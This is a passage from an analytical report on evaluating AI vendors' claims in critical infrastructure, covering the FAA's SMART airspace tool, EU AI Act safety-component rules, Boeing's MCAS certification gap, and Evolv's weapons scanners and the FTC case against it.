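"Manages" is a strong word for what Flyways does. Airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, use it to help choose routes, while FAA controllers direct the aircraft. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines calls it a decision-making aid. The 40% might include every flight by an airline that has bought the software, or only flights whose dispatchers followed a suggestion, which could be far fewer.

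Even so, the claim matters. If it is roughly right, dispatchers have used ASI's software in real service, on American routes and in American weather, and were free to ignore it. Neither IBM nor Hughes had evidence like that when the FAA chose between them in 1988. Peyton says Alaska's own dispatchers took some convincing.

Airlines' experience with Flyways transfers only partly to national planning, because a national planner can't treat other traffic as a given the way an airline can. Suppose a storm leaves a gap that can take 30 aircraft an hour. If one airline's software sends ten flights through it, all ten save time. If a national tool recommends the gap to 50 flights without allowing for the effect of its own advice, it will cause a new jam. Someone also has to divide the 30 places among competing airlines, which an airline planning its own fleet never has to do. Flyways could therefore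 be at the top technology readiness level for airline dispatch while SMART is several levels lower for the whole airspace.

No other country can supply the missing evidence. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that none has a working tool like SMART, though Europe's air traffic authority is testing one.

ASI's claim also makes the FAA's results harder to interpret. If Flyways already finds good routes for 40% of flights, SMART has less room to improve them. An evaluator should report SMART's savings separately for airlines that use Flyways and airlines that don't.

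### The claim about 180 flights

When the FAA extended SMART in November, it credited the tool with helping to reroute 180 flights over 50 days. By the agency's count, each flight was 10 minutes shorter on average and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That adds up to 30 hours of flying and about 14,400 gallons. The two averages are consistent, since 80 gallons in 10 minutes is a plausible rate for a regional jet. The tool helped reroute fewer than four flights a day across three major airports, which is unsurprising given its limited use.

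To judge the 10 minutes, a buyer has to know what the FAA compared the flights with. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, and Pope both report the averages without a comparison. Perhaps the agency subtracted the new route's time from the time in the original flight plan. But dispatchers and controllers shorten routes every day without SMART as storms move and airspace clears. If a flight plan allowed 130 minutes, the SMART route took 120, and staff would have found a 123-minute route anyway, the tool saved three minutes rather than 10.

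An average over rerouted flights also leaves out any delay to other aircraft in the airspace that received them. The FAA's best example, a flight from Tampa to Dallas, saved 42 minutes, more than four times the average, but a single flight chosen for its result is weak evidence about the others. A direct flight between those cities also goes nowhere near Washington, so either planners were using SMART outside the announced area or the example did not come from the Washington trial.

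The FAA could have measured the real saving with the same number of flights by drawing lots for each recommendation, so that 90 flights got the new route and 90 followed the usual process. If flight times typically vary by about 20 minutes around the plan, comparing the two groups would give the saving to within about 6 minutes either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a true saving of 10 minutes clearly from zero. At 10 minutes per flight, the second group would have missed out on a total saving of 15 hours of flying.

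Local managers refuse some recommendations, which would lengthen the trial. If they refused half, the average effect over all recommended flights would halve, and the evaluator would need four times as many flights. Moving one flight can also increase or reduce delays on others nearby, which a flight-by-flight comparison misses. Randomizing whole days would catch those effects but take far longer. If average daily delay has a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the tool cuts it by 2, the evaluator would need about 400 days with the tool and 400 without. Randomizing each recommendation and watching for crowding in nearby airspace would be more practical.

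The FAA's main example of SMART's value is finding gaps between thunderstorms, which are most common in summer. Even the full 90-day trial, from late September to late December, would have tested that function in easier conditions than those in July.

The 180 reroutes also do not test the larger promise, which is to resolve schedule conflicts long before departure. In June the FAA spoke of acting days, weeks and even months ahead. By September, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026), officials spoke of hours, days and weeks. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, gives the goal as "zero delays at the start of the day". This is close to a testable requirement because it contains a measure and a threshold, but it would still need a definition of a delay, a date, and a count of such delays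 under the present system.

Another threshold is the number of useful reroutes SMART would need to cover the cost of the contract, for which the FAA will pay an average of $73 million a year. If a reroute that saves 10 minutes is worth $1,000 to the airline and its passengers together, a figure chosen only for illustration, SMART would need about 200 a day. American airspace handles more than 45,000 flights a day, so that is about one flight in 225, which seems attainable. The true threshold is lower because part of the money buys FMDS. But the value of small time savings is debatable, and much of AERA's projected benefit also depended on them.

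### What lawmakers asked for

On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked Duffy and Bedford to pause SMART. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk document, whether it had skipped or shortened any review to meet the September launch, and whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact AI, the category with the strictest rules in OMB's memorandum M-25-21. Several of their other questions closely match the parts of a sound trial.

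| Part of a trial | What the lawmakers asked | An answer that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures and thresholds | Which data the FAA would track, and which metrics would decide success | A plan dated before 21 September, with figures |
| Operating conditions | How SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages | Separate results for storm days, and a drill in which planners lose the tool |
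| Evaluator | Who would conduct the evaluation and who would oversee the system | A named body outside the programme office, with the full log |
| Stop rule | Which benchmarks would decide whether deployment continued | A written threshold and the official who must act on it |
| The old way of working | Whether staff can override recommendations, and how the FAA records it | A log of accepted, refused and overridden recommendations |

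Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to review the tool and the FAA's plan to introduce it. Johnsson (2026) predicted in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that scrutiny would increase if Democrats won the House in November, which they did.

On 24 November, two weeks after the national extension, 24 House Democrats wrote again. They said they had still received no "substantive information proving the system was properly validated", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. They asked for the validation data and the plans for an outage by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. No answer had become public by early December, though the lawmakers may have received one. Ryan (2026),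 in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, mentions the request for a GAO review but no decision on it.

The lawmakers' criticism has a partisan side, since SMART is a signature project of a Republican administration, but the administration's own AI rules require an agency to be able to answer their questions. The FAA's silence does not prove that it skipped the tests. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who called for an immediate suspension on launch day, said less than two weeks later that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Outside analysts, however, cannot use a private conversation to check the 10-minute figure.

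### Airlines and controllers

Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, welcomed the contract in June and said its members were working closely with the FAA. By September some airline officials were much less comfortable. They could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which summarises the Politico article. They mainly feared that the AI would be deeply involved in daily traffic management, and relaxed when the FAA explained that SMART would at first only generate alternative routes and pass them through existing procedures.

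Airlines can support the idea of SMART and still worry about how the FAA introduces it. If they can opt out, those that expect to gain will take part, and the results will look better than they would if every airline participated. Randomly selecting flights from the participating airlines would give a fair result for those airlines but might not predict what happens to the others.

Controllers have accepted the tool's stated role more readily than the way the FAA introduced it. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports that in June their union's president, Nick Daniels, stressed that people would continue to separate aircraft. In their October letter to Duffy and Bedford, the committee Democrats wrote that front-line safety workers learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all, and had little or no say in the tool's development.

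Lawmakers have also cited unproven reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who objected to the pace. If the reports are true, the retaliation harms the trial as well as the employees. The managers and controllers who receive the recommendations are the people most likely to notice one that makes no sense, and the trial depends on them to report it.

### The ground stop of 13 November

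Three days after the national extension, the FAA halted departures across the country for nearly five hours. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. The agency blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. ASI and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin also denied any link.

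The timing is the only evidence that points to SMART, and it is weak. The FAA's explanation fits the known design, in which people pass recommendations along through existing channels. The agency and the vendor both have an interest in the answer, so an outside review of the failure would still be useful. The episode also shows a drawback of expanding everywhere at once. If only a few centres had used SMART that week, anyone could have seen that the centres without it lost their communications too.

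### What waiting would have cost

The FAA has good reasons to hurry some of its modernisation. After an old system failed and shut down the national airspace in 2023, the agency assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. It judged 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, and GAO found that it had been slow to replace them. Bedford has described the FAA's traffic management tools as "glorified calculators", according to Michigan Public (2026). The controllers' union already called the controller shortage a crisis in 2015, and about 3,000 of the 14,000 controllers it represents are trainees.

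These arguments support some parts of the programme better than others. FMDS will replace an ageing traffic-flow system, so every month of delay prolongs a known risk. SMART is a new planning layer, and postponing it doesn't make the old equipment any worse. Critics in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) likewise say that SMART won't solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

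The shortage of controllers could make SMART more helpful or more of a burden. If SMART spreads traffic more evenly, controllers will have fewer overloaded hours, as the FAA promises. If it sends many marginal suggestions to short-staffed facilities, it will add to their work, and tired managers may approve the suggestions without careful review. The FAA could find out which by counting how often traffic in each sector exceeds its limit and measuring how much time local managers spend on recommendations.

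Waiting the 40 days would have cost roughly $3 million, based on the FAA's own figures. If each of the other 21 centres had produced reroutes at the Washington rate, they would have rerouted about 3,000 flights and saved 500 hours of flying, worth about $3 million at $1,000 a flight. The estimate is generous to SMART because it credits the tool with the whole 10 minutes saved per flight. The contract is worth $73 million a year, so the wait would have paid for itself if it gave even a one-in-twenty chance of stopping a useless tool a year sooner. If only half the money is for SMART, the chance would have to be about one in twelve.

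Waiting through a summer of thunderstorms would have greater drawbacks and be harder to justify. Real use also produces evidence that no laboratory can, so it was defensible to start with limited use and have people check every recommendation. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that the agency should not put too much trust in the AI until it has proved itself repeatedly, which is "going to take a while". A run of uneventful reroutes could never be enough proof on its own. By the rule of three, 180 reroutes without a safety problem would show only that such problems affect fewer than about 1.7% of them, so safety has to depend mainly on the controllers' separate role.

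The FAA can still collect most of the evidence on efficiency. It no longer has regions without SMART, but it can randomise individual recommendations anywhere in the country, and national use should supply enough recommendations within weeks. The best time to start is before the summer of 2027, so that the trial includes storms. A trial will be harder to run after that, as FMDS takes over at the command centre and staff lose the habit of planning without the tool.

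## What regulators can demand when they are not the buyer

The FAA can randomise SMART's recommendations because its own staff use the tool. A regulator that wants similar evidence about a private power company's software has no contract with the vendor, so it cannot withhold payment or insist on an acceptance test. It has to use its legal powers, each of which exposes a different kind of overstatement by the vendor.

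| Power | Example | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors | Gaps in the evidence, before anyone uses the system | The regulator sees mostly the maker's own tests |
| Technical standards | American grid operators must follow approved reliability standards | Whether the operator follows a required practice | Standards take years to write and seldom state how accurate software must be |
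| Demands for information | European authorities can ask for a provider's technical file | Test results that never reached the brochure | Somebody has to know what to ask for |
| Incident reports | Nuclear plants must report certain failures within hours | Faults that appear only in service | A plausible wrong answer may never look like an incident |
| Penalties for deceptive claims | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising | Whether the vendor had evidence when it made the claim | Usually arrives after the sale |

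### Europe's rules for safety components

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that these duties also apply to providers based outside the Union, so an American vendor selling to a Spanish waterworks has to comply.

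The EU AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" AI. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This is much narrower than the eleven sectors in the EU's directive on critical infrastructure. The Act covers medical devices separately, through existing product law, while aviation and railways mostly keep their own rules.

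What regulators can demand then depends on what counts as a safety component, and lawmakers changed that definition in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. According to the preamble, systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience have no safety function.

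A vendor could sell the same pump-fault detector as a way to prevent dangerous losses of water pressure or as a way to cut maintenance costs. The detector is probably high-risk under the first description, but the vendor will argue that it is not under the second. The amendment kept the part of the definition about failure, so a regulator could answer that a missed fault might leave a hospital without water. It is unsettled how much weight that part will carry against the vendor's stated purpose.

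A bolder claim brings heavier legal duties. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by Paul, Weiss, describes draft European Commission guidance under which providers of multi-purpose systems must exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, or the high-risk duties apply. So a sales team that adds "protects your network" to a leaflet could change the product's legal status. Buyers run a similar risk, because a utility that buys software sold as a way to save money and uses it to keep people safe can itself become the provider in law and take on the paperwork that comes with that role.

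### What the provider must write down, and who checks it

The provider of a high-risk system must compile a technical file before selling it. The file must describe the system's intended purpose, training data and test methods, and include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. The instructions for users must state how accurate the system is, by which measure, and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. The provider must also keep logs, plan for human oversight and monitor how the system performs after the sale. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days.

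These duties cover the function, the measure and many of the operating conditions that a testable requirement needs. However, the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, with no numerical threshold, and does not oblige providers to compare their systems with what staff already achieve. A pump fault detector that found only the faults the old alarm finds could meet every duty.

The provider also assesses its own compliance. Among the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessors. Authorities can demand the technical documentation afterwards and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. Providers register infrastructure systems with national authorities and not in the public database, so a utility cannot look up which products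 vendors have declared.

None of these requirements apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

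A vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A pump detector first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2032 without a technical file. Vendors therefore have a reason to leave their products unchanged, or to describe each change as minor.

### Nuclear power, the grid and aviation

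Sector regulators usually know much more about the equipment than a general AI authority does. They differ in how they handle AI that changes.

The NRC had no regulation specific to AI when it reviewed its rules in 2024, so it applies its existing rules. Under a long-standing rule, section 50.59, a plant may change its equipment or procedures without the commission's prior approval unless the change would, for example, more than minimally raise the likelihood of a malfunction or make a new type of accident possible. The plant's own engineers write that evaluation, keep it on file and send the commission a summary at least every two years. This works fairly well for a new pump because engineers know how pumps fail. It is much harder to judge whether a retrained model makes a malfunction slightly or considerably more likely, because rare failures are hard to test. In May 2025, President Trump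 ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so these details may change.

Electricity regulators have weaker powers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes the reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a standard, send it back or order a new one, but it can't write one itself. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day, but the standards bind grid companies, not the firms that sell them software, and generally don't cover local distribution lines. If a vendor overstates what its forecasting tool can do, regulators hold the grid company responsible for the result.

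The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest on machine learning. In its 2024 guidance, it asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and monitor the system in service. The guidance covers only models that do not keep learning after approval. In November 2025 EASA published proposed specifications for consultation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendments kept the existing aviation approval bodies, including EASA, in place, but that rule-makers must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

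Freezing the model gives the regulator a definite thing to approve. It also means that an airline could fly for years with a worse model than the maker already has, a real drawback when models are improving this quickly. EASA's answer depends on quick approval of changes. Aviation also has a bad precedent of a regulator approving one version and the maker delivering another.

### The version of the 737 MAX that the FAA knew

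Boeing's 737 MAX, which contained no AI, had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that pushed the nose down in certain conditions by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing added it because larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled.

In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated only when the angle between the wing and the airflow was steep and the g-force was high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. As a result, one faulty angle sensor could repeatedly set off a strong nose-down command.

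The DOT's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. By then the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. In 2019, a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the certification documents never presented MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's assessment was adequate.

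Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and respond within about four seconds. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test and called the result catastrophic. The FAA did not learn of that test until after the crashes.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody corrected the software. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a correction. So better information alone would not have been enough, just as it was not enough with the Advanced Automation System.

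The failure was that the regulator still had an early description on file after the product had changed. Blaming delegation would be too simple, because the FAA cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, and Boeing's staff understood the aircraft better than anyone. Software that a vendor retrains every month could open the same gap much faster, and the change might not involve a design decision that anybody would think to report. Boeing's engineers chose 2.5 degrees, whereas a vendor that retrains a model may not know which of its behaviours have changed.

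A regulator can partly protect itself by tying its approval to a fixed version of the software and a short list of measured limits, such as the largest command the software can give, the inputs it relies on and its error rate under named conditions. For each new version, the maker would have to remeasure everything on the list and submit the old and new figures side by side. On the Boeing 737 MAX, such a comparison would have made it hard to miss that the furthest the MCAS software could move the stabilizer in one activation had risen from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The AI Act requires less. A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but for critical infrastructure the provider does that assessment, as it did the first, and makes the initial judgment of whether the modification is substantial.

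### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to look for concealed weapons. Visitors keep their bags and coats on, so queues move faster than at a metal detector. Its customers include stadiums, hospitals and schools. The company could sell the scanners on the strength of its own claims, without a regulator's approval.

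In 2021 Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". The same year Evolv allowed the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, part of the University of Southern Mississippi, to test the scanner. The centre's public report gave it 2.84 points out of 3. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* later described a private version, which IPVM, a research firm that studies security equipment, had obtained through a records request. In that version the scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives and missed them in about ten of 24 walk-throughs (42%). With so few trials the true miss rate could be between about 22% and 63%, but even the lowest rate in that range would mean that the scanner does not detect every large knife.

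In a draft from January 2022, an Evolv employee struck out the statement that "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 replied that it used tracked changes to collect feedback and did not let Evolv edit the report directly. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* adds that Evolv paid for the testing and set the evaluation criteria, and that neither side disclosed the payment. Evolv's marketing called NCS4 a "fully independent third party". Evolv did not dispute the private report's findings, but said it told customers about the scanner's limits in confidence because publishing them would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold details of which knives the scanner misses, but a poor justification for advertising that it detects them all.

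In March 2022 the school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv's scanners for 13 schools at a cost of $3.7 million. On 31 October a student carried a knife through the scanners at Proctor High School and stabbed another student several times. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the district replaced the scanners there with ten metal detectors. It kept the scanners in the other 12 schools because it could not afford to remove them. Staff later found three more knives in those schools, each time because somebody had reported it. Evolv changed the promise on its homepage from "Weapons-Free Zones" to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones".

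After the stabbing, Utica school officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the FTC says the false alarm rate then reached 50%. At an ordinary setting the scanner was quick but missed weapons, and at a higher one it caught more but also stopped people carrying laptops and water bottles. Evolv could truthfully claim good detection at one setting and short queues at another, but its brochure promised both at once. A buyer who had asked for the detection and false alarm rates at a single setting would have found this out before signing. NBC Chicago reports that scanners in Rockford, Illinois, did detect five knives, but they also raised repeated false alarms on devices such as laptops and cost the district more than $2.5 million.

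Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* describes how Evolv also amended a press release about UK government testing to say instead that an independent firm had "tested and validated" its scanner. That firm, Metrix NDT, replied that it had tested the scanner but had not validated it, because judging the results was outside its remit.

### Thirty days in the subway

In the summer of 2024 New York's police tried the scanners in the subway, which Mayor Eric Adams had called his administration's "Sputnik moment". Soon after the trial ended he described it as "very impressive", according to ArcaMax, without publishing any figures. The police released them in October, in a statement of four sentences. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the counts for 30 days at 20 stations:

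- 2,749 scans, or about 91 a day;
- 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%;
- 12 knives, some of which may have been legal to carry;
- no guns.

On these figures, at most 12 of the 130 alarms, about one in eleven, were for a weapon. The transit system carries more than three million riders on a working day. If officers scanned every rider and the false alarm rate stayed the same, there would be roughly 130,000 false alarms a day. The police did not say how long a scan took, how many officers it needed or how many riders refused.

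The subway trial found no guns, but this is almost no evidence about whether the scanner can detect one, because nobody knows whether any passenger was carrying a gun. Critics still took the result as proof of failure, and the Legal Aid Society called the programme "objectively a failure". To measure detection, officers would have had to search people who set off no alarm, or send colleagues through with dummy weapons. The test centre's 24 walk-throughs with known weapons were better evidence on detection than the 2,749 subway scans. The subway trial did measure false alarms on real passengers, which the small test could not do well.

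### What the FTC could and could not do

On 26 November 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to sue Evolv and settle at the same time. They alleged that the company had falsely claimed its scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. By then the scanners were in more than 800 schools. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises a second charge, that Evolv had presented the university centre's test as independent although it had helped to design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings.

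The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the settlement, which a judge signed on 5 December. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may no longer make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it already holds reliable evidence for them. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, which usually ran for several years.

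Evolv paid no fine and gave no refunds. Ferguson explains that, under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the part of the law the FTC relied on allows orders about present and future conduct but not the recovery of money for past violations. He thought the right to cancel was at the very edge of the FTC's authority. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv*, supported the complaint but thought the right to cancel went too far. According to TipRanks' *Evolv sees $3.9M of ARR possibly impacted by right to cancel*, the company estimated that the right could affect about 237 scanners and $3.9 million of yearly revenue, which is slightly more than Utica alone had paid for its system.

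Utica may not have qualified, because the right covered contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, and its board had bought the scanners in March 2022. The order also excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because the FTC thought they had seen for themselves what they were buying. But a school that ran a pilot like the subway trial, which also lasted 30 days, would have learned about false alarms and almost nothing about missed knives.

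According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv said the FTC had objected to its old marketing and had not challenged the product's core efficacy. That is true of the settlement, but the complaint alleged that the scanners missed weapons.

| Step | When | What it added | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test report | Early 2022 | The scanner missed about ten of 24 large knives | Evolv, the test centre and whichever customers they told |
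| Records request and press reports | Later in 2022 | The same result, and Evolv's deletions | The public |
| Utica stabbing | October 2022 | A real knife got through; more sensitivity brought 50% false alarms | The district, then the public |
| Subway trial | Summer 2024, released in October | A false alarm rate on ordinary passengers | The public, without most of the details |
| FTC complaint | November 2024 | A federal charge that the claims lacked support and the test was not independent | The public, and the schools offered cancellation |

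The most useful fact about detection came out first but reached the fewest buyers. Each later step cost more, and the only official action came about three years after the test.

### Other cases against false AI claims

In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The next year it acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general writing, the detector was 53% accurate, barely better than chance. Enforcement also shifts with politics. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool and one of the original five cases, in line with the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI.

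The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, so it acts when a company misleads people who buy its shares or invest their savings with it. In March 2024 two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a restaurant ordering system that needed human help with most orders. Such cases help infrastructure buyers only incidentally, when a vendor has made the same misleading claim to both investors and buyers.

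State authorities have acted in cases closer to critical infrastructure. In September 2024, Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records in at least four large hospitals. The company had advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations" (invented or false statements) below one in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would require checking 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. The state said the company's measures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures.

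The False Claims Act has the largest penalties, up to three times the government's loss plus a fine for each claim, and it rewards employees who report fraud. It applies only where federal money is involved, so it protects an agency as a buyer or funder. In July 2025 Illumina paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies genetic sequencers with insecure software while vouching for their security. A vendor that invented an accuracy figure to win a contract would face similar arguments. But in 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government pays despite knowing that a requirement has been broken, this is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. The FAA's habit of paying late contractors in return for new promises would therefore have weakened a lawsuit against them.

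Of the cases here, Evolv and Pieces involve critical infrastructure most directly, through schools, hospitals and a subway. None of the cases concerned software that runs a power grid, a water system or air traffic control. That is weak evidence that vendors in those fields are more honest, because utilities buy under confidential contracts and tend to settle disputes privately, and few of their customers see the vendors' marketing.

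### Whether penalties can come in time

A penalty did not help the student in Utica or the passengers on the two Boeings. People usually defend penalties by arguing that punishing one vendor makes the others more careful. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the claims that vendors chose not to publish.

Whether a penalty deters inflated claims depends on its size and the chance that it is imposed. Suppose an inflated claim would earn a vendor an extra $10 million, and the chance that an authority ever acts on it is one in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the claim unprofitable on average. The FTC fined Evolv nothing, and the AI Act's limit for a smaller firm with €100 million in turnover will be €3 million. Evolv also faced investor lawsuits and bad press. Even so, SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers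 Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that the company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026. *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026), also from SecurityInfoWatch, reports that both its products now hold a homeland security designation, which limits a seller's liability after a terrorist attack. The new customers may well be buying an improved product on accurate claims, but their number still suggests that the case would not have done much to deter a rival.

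A regulator doesn't have to wait for harm. Under American advertising law, a company must have evidence for a factual claim when it makes it, so an unsupported claim is unlawful as soon as it is published, even if the product later turns out to work. The AI Act will also let authorities fine a provider whose technical file is missing or false, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Under both rules, an official who reads a striking claim can ask for the test report that same week. This takes staff who can understand the report, and time that agencies usually spend on complaints. For Evolv, the evidence was already on paper. If the FTC had asked in early 2022 what supported the claim about "all the large tactical knives", it could have had the answer before schools signed the first of the contracts that it later allowed them to cancel.
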